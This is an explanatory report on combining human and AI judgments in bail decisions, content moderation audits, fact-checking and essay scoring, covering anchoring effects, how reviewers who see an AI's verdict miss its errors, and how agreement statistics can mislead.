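People changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), partly because they already agreed with the program in most cases. They had disagreed with it 1,458 times and switched to its answer in 340 of those cases (23%). Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

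Measured as a share of initial disagreements, people were at least as willing to follow predictions that a defendant would commit a new crime as predictions that a defendant would stay out of trouble. Seeing predictions of a new crime reduced the number of disagreements from 309 to 229, or by 26%. Seeing predictions of staying out of trouble reduced it from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people responded more to the second kind of prediction. More people did switch in that direction, but there were also far more disagreements of that kind to begin with.

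Follow-up experiments tested ways to get people to use the program's predictions more. Telling participants what each defendant had actually done made no clear difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed, so people can still be persuaded to abandon an answer they have committed to. This is a reason for caution in courts, where avoiding blame may also give judges an incentive to follow the official recommendation.

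Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the algorithm's advice, so we can't attribute their low deference to that order. The algorithm's stated accuracy of 68% may have given them little reason to change their minds.

### Giving advice only when the first answer looks wrong

If people judge first, a system can also use their answer to determine whether to show its advice. Noti and Chen built one that compares a person's prediction with the algorithm's and shows the algorithm's only if it is likely to be closer to the truth. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that people in an earlier experiment had made without seeing a risk score.

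In an online test of the system, 1,096 participants each assessed 50 defendants. Everyone made a prediction before any advice appeared, so the experiment compared ways of giving advice after a first answer. It did not test whether people do better when they judge before seeing advice than when they see the advice first.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Weight of advice |
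|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| In cases chosen at random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| In every case | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The selective system gave advice in 37% of cases, and it was right about whether to advise 74% of the time. People who received its advice did better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate every time. But the algorithm alone scored about 0.80, and someone who answered 30% for every defendant would again have scored about 0.781. The system mainly brought people close to the algorithm's accuracy while leaving them the final decision.

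Noti and Chen also report that people with selective advice beat the algorithm on a simpler measure, the average distance between a prediction and the outcome. That measure favours extreme answers. Someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have beaten both, so the Brier score is a better guide.

The last row of the table isn't a realistic target either, because choosing when to give advice by looking at the outcome gives people a hint about what happened. If someone answers 30% and then receives advice of 50%, the defendant must have missed court or been arrested. Otherwise the advice would have been further from the truth than the person's answer, and the system would not have shown it.

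People gave much more weight to occasional advice than to constant advice. In the selective condition, people saw a message that their prediction was likely to have a large error, which may have persuaded some to change it. But people who received advice at random saw a neutral message and still gave the advice a weight of 0.77. Within that group, those who happened to receive less advice followed it more closely. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it.

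Constant advice also changed people's first answers. The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%. People who saw no advice predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. The share was 2.2% among people who saw the algorithm's estimate after every answer, and 11% in the selective group.

A person who has seen hundreds of scores may start to give answers similar to the algorithm's, even before seeing the score for the current case. Their first answers may become more accurate on average but add less information to the algorithm's scores, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on those answers as an independent check. Showing scores less often, or sometimes withholding them at random, could help keep people's judgments distinct from the algorithm's.

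### Can online participants stand in for judges?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately recruited lay people instead of judges, though most of the participants had served on a jury. They argue that judges differ too much in experience and attitudes for a fair comparison, and that some already use such tools. But random assignment would deal with most of that by spreading those differences across the groups. The bigger difficulty is finding enough judges to take part.

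Judges are probably susceptible to the same errors as lay people. Green and Chen cite an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) in which legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Although the roll was obviously irrelevant, those who rolled a high number proposed eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

The laboratory task is still very different from a judge's work. Participants made predictions and earned money for accuracy, while judges make decisions that also depend on the law and on how they weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety. Judges also use a tool for years, and a 20-minute experiment can't show how their use of it changes over that time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where risk scores influenced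 sentences but judges used them less over time.

The most important difference between the experiments and court may be what people know. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little useful independent knowledge for a first answer to preserve. A judge who has read a hospital letter or heard from a defendant's employer knows more, and may give that knowledge too little weight if she sees the score first. Experiments with short profiles could therefore underestimate the value of judging first in court.

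But a judge's extra impressions are not always useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between relevant facts that a tool can't detect and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Judging first preserves both, so whether it would improve decisions depends partly on which has more influence. The experiments with online participants can't show which does.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that field studies have generally changed whether professionals see an algorithm's output or how prominent it is. In Utah, for example, Imai and colleagues compared judges' decisions with and without a score. A similar trial could have judges record a decision in half of their cases before the score appears on screen, which would be fairly easy where judges already decide online.

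A gain in accuracy as small as Green and Chen's would be hard to detect in such a trial. Even if every outcome were known, the trial would need roughly 17,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size. The Utah trial had fewer than 10,000 in total. Such a trial could more easily show whether the order changes how often judges depart from the recommendation, and in which kinds of cases.

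## Do moderators and fact-checkers decide differently after seeing the AI's verdict?

People who label text or check facts agree with an AI's verdict much more often after seeing it, and they miss many of its mistakes. It is less clear whether judging first would prevent this, because the studies either compare seeing a verdict with not seeing one or have everyone judge first. Most of the evidence comes from students and paid online workers, and very little from professional moderators.

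### Where people review an AI's decisions

A platform may ask a person to review a flagged post, an appeal against a removal, or a sample of past decisions. AI now makes a growing share of these decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of the requests for human review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) calls this approach "AI-first enforcement", meaning that an AI makes the enforcement decisions, whether or not a person later sees them.

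An experiment at Snapchat gives some idea of what a moderator might see when reviewing a flagged post. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), moderators had to decide whether a post broke the platform's rules. Even the plainest screen described the post as reported and potentially harmful, so moderators knew that someone or something had found it suspicious. Other versions also showed the rule that the post supposedly broke, or highlighted the offending words. The researchers designed these screens for the study, so the ones moderators use every day may look different.

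A reviewer handling an appeal against a removal knows the first verdict even if the screen doesn't show it, because the appeal itself implies that the content was removed. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The reversal rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest, and reviewers who know the first verdict may be reluctant to overturn it. Users can also take disputes to outside bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026).

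In a quality audit, the platform can choose whether to show reviewers the first verdict. Meta says it compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system, and keeps evaluating it afterwards. Meta doesn't say whether those reviewers see the AI's decision before making their own, or what reviewers see when they handle appeals.

This detail affects how to interpret Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people, reported in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The comparison is fair only if Meta looks for the models' errors and people's errors in the same way. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, have asked the company to run regular audits and publish its test results (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content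 Moderation At Scale*). To judge those results, outsiders would also need to know what the auditors saw.

### Why an audit can miss most of the errors

Suppose an AI labels 1,000 posts and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers see each post with the AI's label and decide whether the label is correct. If they accept 60% of the wrong labels, they find only 40 errors, so the audit reports an error rate of 4% instead of 10%:

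measured error rate = true error rate × share of wrong labels that reviewers reject

This assumes that reviewers never reject a correct label. If they also rejected 2% of the 900 correct labels, the audit would report 58 errors. That is closer to the true number, but only because the 18 correct labels they rejected would partly offset the wrong labels they missed.

Adding reviewers can make a wrong AI label more likely to be accepted. If five people see the label and each independently has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority will accept it 68% of the time. Majority voting helps only when each reviewer is more likely than not to reject the wrong label.

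Hiding the AI's label from reviewers solves this problem, but someone then has to settle the disagreements between them and the AI. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the AI mislabels 100 of 1,000 posts, and reviewers who don't see its label are wrong 5% of the time. They will disagree with the AI on 95 of the posts it got wrong, but also on 45 of the 900 it got right.

| Audit of 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong | Errors reported |
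|---|---|
| One reviewer sees the label | 40 |
| Majority of five reviewers who see the label | 32 |
| One reviewer doesn't see the label, and every disagreement counts as an AI error | 140 |
| The same, but an expert who is always right settles the disagreements | 95 |

Statistics offices faced this problem long before AI, when they began checking the codes clerks had assigned to written answers. According to Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, checkers miss at least half of the errors when they can see the first code. They find more when they can't see it, but this method costs more and they make mistakes of their own.

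Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, found a smaller effect in the coding of American death certificates. Their best estimate was that clerks got 4.27% of codes wrong. Checkers who saw the clerk's code put the figure at 3.67%, and experts who saw two clerks' codes put it at 3.05%. By that estimate, the checkers missed about a seventh of the errors and the experts more than a quarter. But the checkers knew that others would review their work, unlike in their normal job, so they may have been unusually careful.

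Published accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether reviewers saw the AI's verdict. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". That suggests an error rate of 2.4%. If the reviewers could see the automated decisions and missed half of the errors, the true rate would be 4.8%, or 2.4 million more errors per 100 million decisions.

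A platform can estimate how many errors its audit misses by secretly adding labels that it knows are wrong. If reviewers accept 60% of these, they catch only 40%, so the platform can divide a measured error rate of 4% by 0.4 to estimate a true rate of 10%. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Which mistakes do reviewers catch?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people catch different kinds of mistakes. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports and asked them to check statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote these statements themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Each person checked ten statements, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

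People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

An audit would therefore understate some AI systems' error rates more than others'. If one system mistyped 10% of its figures and another broke the rules in 10%, these catch rates would give measured error rates of 8.2% and 3.1%, even though the systems were equally inaccurate. Moderation may have the same problem, because mistakes about how a policy applies are harder to see than an obviously wrong label.

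People also rejected fewer figures when disagreeing took more effort. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they missed more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. An audit that asks for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees could therefore report fewer errors without being any more accurate.

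Beck and colleagues also tried offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants and making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. Neither change made a clear difference. Participants who had expressed a more negative view of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Everyone in the experiment saw the suggestions, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without them.

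### How suggestions change labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people who saw AI suggestions with people who didn't. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York discussions about Covid and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines or stress during the pandemic.

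One group saw only the excerpts. The other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, using the majority's labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

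The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels that apply and adds few that don't. The last figure comes from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole improvement came from people choosing labels closer to GPT-4's. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with another model, Llama 3.1, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

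The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. Without suggestions, people found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when suggestions were shown. This made one of the rarest motives look common.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster. The three groups with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, including time spent rating the suggestions, while people working alone took 54 seconds. Workers with and without suggestions did equally well on a few easy excerpts that tested whether they understood the task, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

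Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the truth, but 0.44 when they used the labels of people working alone, so checking one model against another would not have solved the problem. The two models may have interpreted the themes similarly to each other but differently from people.

A much smaller test found little effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotional tone of 40 Polish texts with an AI's labels on screen, and agreed with the AI and each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the AI's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again. Two people are too few to outweigh the larger experiment, but the slowdown still matters. A platform could limit it by hiding the labels only in a random sample of cases.

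### When agreement is hard to interpret

When content is disputed, there may be no accepted answer to show whether people were right to move towards the AI's label. Greater agreement could mean that they are applying the rules more consistently or that they have stopped using their own judgment.

Consistency matters in moderation because a platform has to make one decision about each post, and it seems unfair if that decision depends on which moderator receives it. Calabrese and colleagues therefore treat the platform's policy as the standard for a correct answer, even though people disagree about what is hateful. If an AI applies the policy well, moderators who move towards its labels will treat similar posts more consistently.

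Some of the labels that people added in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may have been correct ones that others had missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), workers labelled texts for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being male or vegetarian, and an expert later reviewed the disputed cases. In those cases, the labels that workers had applied were nearly always right, but for most attributes they had missed many that they should have applied, often around half. The AI had found some of those. The workers probably missed less in the rest of the data.

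People may instead have dropped their own understanding of a label and applied it as the AI did. One theme in the New York data was health education and support from community organisations. On this theme, GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against people working alone, but 0.76 against people who had seen its suggestions. If GPT-4 applies "support" differently from how residents use the word, the labels from people who saw its suggestions no longer measure what residents mean.

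Agreement among people who have all seen the same suggestion is also weak evidence that the suggestion is right. Suppose five moderators working alone would vote three to two to remove a post, but all five vote to remove it after seeing the AI's label. The post is removed either way, but the platform can no longer tell that two moderators would have kept it.

Disagreements among moderators can be useful. *Venire* (Koshy and Choi, 2024) describes a system that learns from records of past decisions to predict which cases would divide a community's moderators, so that a panel can review them. If moderators had seen an AI's label before making those decisions, the records might contain fewer disagreements, and the system would find fewer cases for the panel even if the posts were just as divisive.

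The evidence doesn't settle whether the AI makes moderators more consistent or they simply defer to it, and the answer probably varies by label. Recording moderators' own answers before they see the AI's would help to distinguish the two. If they then change their answer and can point to something they had missed in the post, the AI has probably made them more consistent, but if they find nothing new, they may simply have deferred. *WhoSaidIt* revealed the AI's labels only after people had made their own judgment, because of concerns about anchoring.

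### Showing fact-checkers the evidence without the verdict

Researchers can usually check whether a factual claim is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also had help from an AI that searched for evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

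Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of workers. The researchers used these harder sentences to compare nine forms of help, each with a different group of people.

Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of AI help that clearly improved overall accuracy. People who saw this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence made no clear difference.

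Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence level also led people to follow the AI's mistakes, while the effect of showing a verdict alone was uncertain.

In a later round, seeing the evidence no longer helped workers on the harder sentences, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence level, made them less accurate than working alone. The AI had not changed, but these workers, drawn from the same pool, had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% across all the sentences.

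Jain and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that used the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people otherwise. The rule was right 89.3% of the time when the people had no help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, both better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off partly because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

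This experiment varied what people saw, not whether they saw it before or after making a first judgment. Its results suggest that a platform could also protect reviewers' judgment by showing them the facts an AI has found and hiding the AI's verdict until they have decided.

### Does judging first protect people from bad advice?

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) found that people followed bad AI advice even after making their own judgments first. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. After choosing a contestant in each of five transcripts, they saw an AI's choices and could keep their own or switch.

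The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. When it was right in three, it improved people's accuracy whether or not they were told how often it was right. When it was right in only one, it made them less accurate than they had been on their own, unless they were told. Answering first did not prevent this loss, but everyone answered first, so the loss might have been larger if people had seen the AI's choices from the start.

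Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used the same order for a different task in an experiment in Osaka. They gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles and asked what percentage of each text a person had written. An older model, GPT-2, had written the rest. Spotting machine-written text is different from spotting false news, because both people and machines can write true or false stories.

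Students answered, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and then answered again. The researchers measured accuracy as 100 minus the distance between the student's answer and the true percentage. On this measure, always answering 50% would score about 60.

| Source of advice | First answer | Advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Another student | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

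Both groups' final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the advice, as one would expect when people combine estimates with different errors. Students gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 than to advice from another student. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate on average, so this difference in weight may partly explain why the GPT-4 group improved more.

Fu and Hanaki also describe experiments by Groh and colleagues (2022) on deepfake videos, in which people who saw an AI's prediction outperformed both people working alone and the AI. The experiments compared having a prediction with not having one, so they support showing people the AI's output but don't show when to do so. The tie-breaker reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which included deepfake data from people who had answered first, didn't vary the order either.

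### Studies of working moderators

Professional moderators might be less likely than online workers to follow an AI's mistakes, because they know the rules and review posts every day. Calabrese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that published research with real moderators was scarce, and their own study included only 25 moderators.

Each of the 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted. The explanations came from an existing dataset, and the researchers deliberately made some wrong. One post in ten broke no rule.

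Highlighting saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or about 7%, but showing them the rule saved no time. Neither clearly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that moderators can ignore an AI's verdict. Even the posts without an explanation came with a warning that they were potentially harmful, so no group judged posts without the suggestion. The researchers also measured accuracy against labels from online workers, so some of the decisions they counted as errors may have been right.

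Other studies with working moderators were about different questions. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) found that AI tools saved a team that moderates voice forums 40% of its time and cut its costs by 17%. Koshy and Choi watched community moderators use their system on real cases and found that it helped them resolve difficult ones more confidently, though not necessarily more accurately.

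None of these studies compared moderators who judged before seeing the AI's verdict with moderators who saw it from the start. The Snapchat experiment could be adapted to do this by showing the verdict from the start for some posts and only after the moderator had answered for others. With 800 posts per moderator in each condition, the researchers could also check whether the order matters more for posts that the AI gets wrong.

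## How do testing programmes combine human and machine essay scores?

Testing programmes average the two scores, use the machine's score to decide whether a second person should read the essay, or report the machine's score and have people score only some essays. The third design saves the most human work but lets more of the machine's mistakes reach students. Texas uses it for its school tests, and the TOEFL English test appears to have moved towards it. Machine scores usually match human scores about as closely as two people's scores match each other, but that doesn't show that either kind of score measures good writing.

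### How a machine learns to score essays

An essay-scoring engine is trained on essays that people have already scored. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Texas gathered 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, and programmed its engine to give the scores a person would have given.

Traditional engines rely on features that their designers choose. The best known is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and the TOEFL. ETS (2020) lists grammatical errors, sentence variety and sophistication of vocabulary among e-rater's features. Software measures these in each essay, and a statistical method finds the weights that bring the weighted total closest to the human scores. The engine then applies the same weights to new essays.

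Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of essays, but the engine copies any mistake that raters make consistently. If raters score long essays half a point too high, the engine learns to do the same. Comparing its scores with those of the same raters would then make this mistake look like accuracy.

A language model can score an essay without a list of chosen features. Developers can train it on human scores, but it can then copy the raters' mistakes. They can instead give it the scoring guide and ask for a score. This second method depends less on a particular group of raters, but nobody has fitted the scores to the programme's standard. A language model's score is also harder to explain than a weighted total of features.

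Texas officials told The Austin Chronicle that their scoring engine is not AI "such as ChatGPT". Walter Stroup, an education researcher, replied that it still learns from scored examples and applies what it has learned to new essays. Both are right, and any engine that learns from raters' scores risks copying their mistakes.

### One essay under three designs

Suppose a person gives an essay 4 out of 6 and a machine gives it 5. The table shows what happens under some typical rules.

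| Design | Rule | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average the two scores if they are at most one point apart. Otherwise, average two people's scores. | 4.5 |
| Check, half-point threshold | Report the person's score if the gap is at most half a point. Otherwise, average two people's scores. | 4 if the second person also gives 4, or 4.5 if they give 5 |
| Check, one-point threshold | The same, but the gap can be up to one point. | 4 |
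| Machine alone, with a sample | Report the machine's score, except for a random 10% of essays that people score. | 5, or 4 if the essay is in the sample |

All three designs are independent combination, provided that the person can't see the machine's score. They differ in how much the machine can influence the result. When the machine is only a check, it can change the final score only by triggering another human reading. When it scores alone, the result also depends on chance, so if 100 students wrote this same essay, about 90 would get a 5 and about 10 would get a 4.

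The designs also need different amounts of human work. With two human readers, every essay needs at least two readings. When the machine score is a check on one human reader, an essay needs a second reading only if the gap between the human and machine scores exceeds the threshold. If that happens with 20% of essays, the average is 1.2 readings per essay, 40% fewer than two. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but requires more second readings.

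Using the engine only to check human scores also limits the damage if it is badly trained. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) introduced a bias to imitate training on a weaker group of test takers. Such an engine would disagree with human raters more often, so a programme using it as a check would need more second readings, but the biased scores would never enter a student's result. If the programme averaged the human and machine scores instead, part of the bias would enter the result.

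### How large tests score essays in 2026

For years, the GRE used the e-rater scoring program as a check on human scores. In 2015, according to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the threshold for disagreement between the two was half a point, and only human scores counted. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores instead.

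ETS's current descriptions are vague. Its *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* explains that e-rater scores essays, but gives no threshold and doesn't explain how that score affects the final one. According to Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, ETS averages the human and machine scores if they closely agree, and otherwise averages two human scores. ETS doesn't say on its scoring page whether raters can see e-rater's score.

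A person and a machine both used to score every TOEFL response, according to TOEFL Resources, a blog about the test. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) describes a larger role for the machine in the version introduced in 2026. People provide scores when the machine has difficulty or estimates a low chance of being right, and they regularly review a random sample of responses. The manual also says that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, but it doesn't make clear whether every response gets a human score. The blog's author got the impression at an ETS event that not every response will. The manual calls the raters "independent", which suggests but doesn't confirm that they don't see the machine's score.

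Texas has published much more about its STAAR tests, which pupils take from third grade through high school. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions. The engine scored all of them, and people also scored 28%. About 10% were chosen at random, about 16% because the engine's score was unlikely to match a person's, and about 2% because the answer was unusual in some other way. When a person scored an answer, that score replaced the engine's.

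The Texas raters did not see the engine's score, which the agency withholds to keep the two scores independent. They scored the answers from scratch, although news reports often describe them as "reviewing" or "double-checking" the machine's work.

Two people read each essay that the state sends for human scoring, and a second person reads a quarter of the shorter answers. By a rough calculation, scoring every response this way would have taken 14.5 million readings in spring 2024, not counting those needed to settle disagreements. The hybrid system needed about 4 million. The Austin Chronicle reports net savings of about $9.8 million.

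Texas was still using the same approach in September 2026, when The Texas Tribune reported that people score at least a quarter of answers. But the state does not use the engine on the Spanish-language STAAR tests, where people score all written answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

### How programmes measure agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that receive the same score from both scorers. It treats a one-point gap and a four-point gap as equally bad. Programmes therefore also use quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each gap by its square and compares the result with chance:

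weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

A weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine gives them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The squared gaps between their scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives 16 pairs with an average squared gap of 2, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88.

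If the machine had given the first essay a 5, exact agreement would still be 75%, but the average squared gap would rise to 2.25 and the chance figure to 2.5. Weighted kappa would drop to 0.10.

Kappa can be high even when some students' scores have large errors. Texas scores the ideas in an essay from 0 to 6. Across the eight essay questions in the random sample, weighted kappa between the engine and the human score averaged 0.88, well above the 0.70 the state requires. But the two scores were identical for only 54% of essays, and they differed by two points or more for nearly one in ten.

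### Can a machine agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Each Texas essay score comes from two models, one trained to predict the first rater's score and the other the second's. In all 16 comparisons, the second model matched the second rater more often than the two raters matched each other. About 17% of the essays were also used to build and test the final models, which may have raised the figures slightly, but the second model's high agreement has a more basic explanation.

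Suppose 60% of raters would give an essay a 4 and the other 40% would give it a 3. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A machine that always gave this essay a 4 would agree with a random rater 60% of the time. A machine can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other by predicting the most common score, without being a better judge of writing than they are.

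Comparisons can also favour the machine by accident. Manna et al. report a correlation of 0.86 between human and machine scores for TOEFL writing, and 0.85 between two people's scores. But the 0.86 compares the machine with the average of two people, which contains less random error than one person's score. If a third person agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other, that person's correlation with their average would be 0.85 / √((1 + 0.85)/2), or about 0.88, slightly higher than the machine's.

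The Texas engine's estimates of its own reliability were useful. On short answers in the random sample, its score matched the final human score 87% of the time, while two human scorers agreed with each other 85% of the time. Among answers the engine had marked as doubtful, these rates fell to 73% and 79%. People also found these answers harder, but their agreement fell less than the engine's, so it makes sense to send them to people.

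### How much does a second score improve reliability?

ETS compared GRE scores from its check design with scores from two or more people without a machine. According to PowerScore's summary, the final writing score was the same about 98% of the time. The check therefore reduced the number of human readings with little effect on final scores.

Agreement between scorers is only one part of reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks people if they take it again. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) reports that two ratings of an essay agree about 97% of the time, differ by one point about 2% of the time, and differ by more than one point in less than 1% of cases. Yet ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives the writing score a reliability of only 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.40 points.

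A rough estimate from these figures is that disagreement between scorers accounts for less than a tenth of the total squared error. If 2% of the ratings differ by one point and 1% by two, the average squared gap is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.06. Averaging two ratings with unrelated errors leaves a quarter of that, or 0.015, as squared error, compared with a total of 0.40², or 0.16. The share would be larger if the 97% describes ratings after ETS has dealt with large disagreements.

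Most of the remaining error probably arises because people write better on some days and topics than on others. A second human or machine score for the same essay can't fix that. A second essay would help more, but ETS cut the GRE from two essays to one in September 2023.

### Do machines score some groups differently?

A machine can match human scores closely on average and still score one group too high or too low. In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and machine scores on GRE and TOEFL essays and found them similar for most groups. One exception was essays from mainland China, which the scoring program e-rater scored higher on average than people did. This may be because some students memorise well-written general passages, which improve the features e-rater measures more than they improve the argument.

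The effect of such a gap depends on how the programme combines the scores. Suppose a machine scores one group half a point higher than human raters do. Averaging the human and machine scores raises the group's results by a quarter of a point, as long as the two scores are close enough to average. Using the machine only to check the human score adds nothing directly. If people score 28% of essays and the machine alone scores the rest, as in Texas, the group gains 0.36 points on average.

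The newer Texas engine shows much smaller gaps. The agency compared human and machine scores for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and English learners. For essays, average human and machine scores differed by at most 0.04 standard deviations in any of these groups, and every essay question stayed within the state's limit of 0.15 for each group. One of the two-point short-answer questions missed one of the state's targets for boys and for English learners.

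These results show that the engine scores the groups much as human raters do. If the raters undervalue one group's writing, the engine can do the same and still pass.

### Disputed scores in Texas

The agency's comparisons also leave out some of the scores that critics complain about. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about eight in ten written answers on one high-school English test received zero after the agency introduced the engine, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored the test. The agency replied that many students who take the autumn test are retaking it after a low score.

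In spring 2024, the engine's average scores for the tenth-grade essay were slightly higher than the human ones in the random sample, so it was not generally harsh. But it automatically gave zero to about 10% of all essays, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or copied at least 80% of their text from the test. People did not score these essays, so we can't tell from the comparison whether they would have agreed. Many of the zeros were surely deserved, and people could check with little effort by scoring a random sample of them.

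School districts have also asked for new human scores. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests in 2025 and about a third received higher scores. As with users' appeals against moderation decisions, this is weak evidence of error, because the districts chose which tests to submit. Human raters also differ. If 60% of raters would give an essay a 4 and it first received a 3, a new rater would raise the score 60% of the time, whether the 3 came from a machine or a person. A fair comparison would have people also rescore a matching set of tests that people had scored the first time.

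### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

A score is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to, such as the ability to build an argument. Two scorers can agree perfectly even if neither measures this ability well. For example, a person who gives some credit for the argument but more for length may often agree with a machine that only counts words.

| Essay | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
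| Short, weak argument | 2 | 2 |
| Short, strong argument | 3 | 2 |
| Long, weak argument | 4 | 5 |
| Long, strong argument | 5 | 5 |

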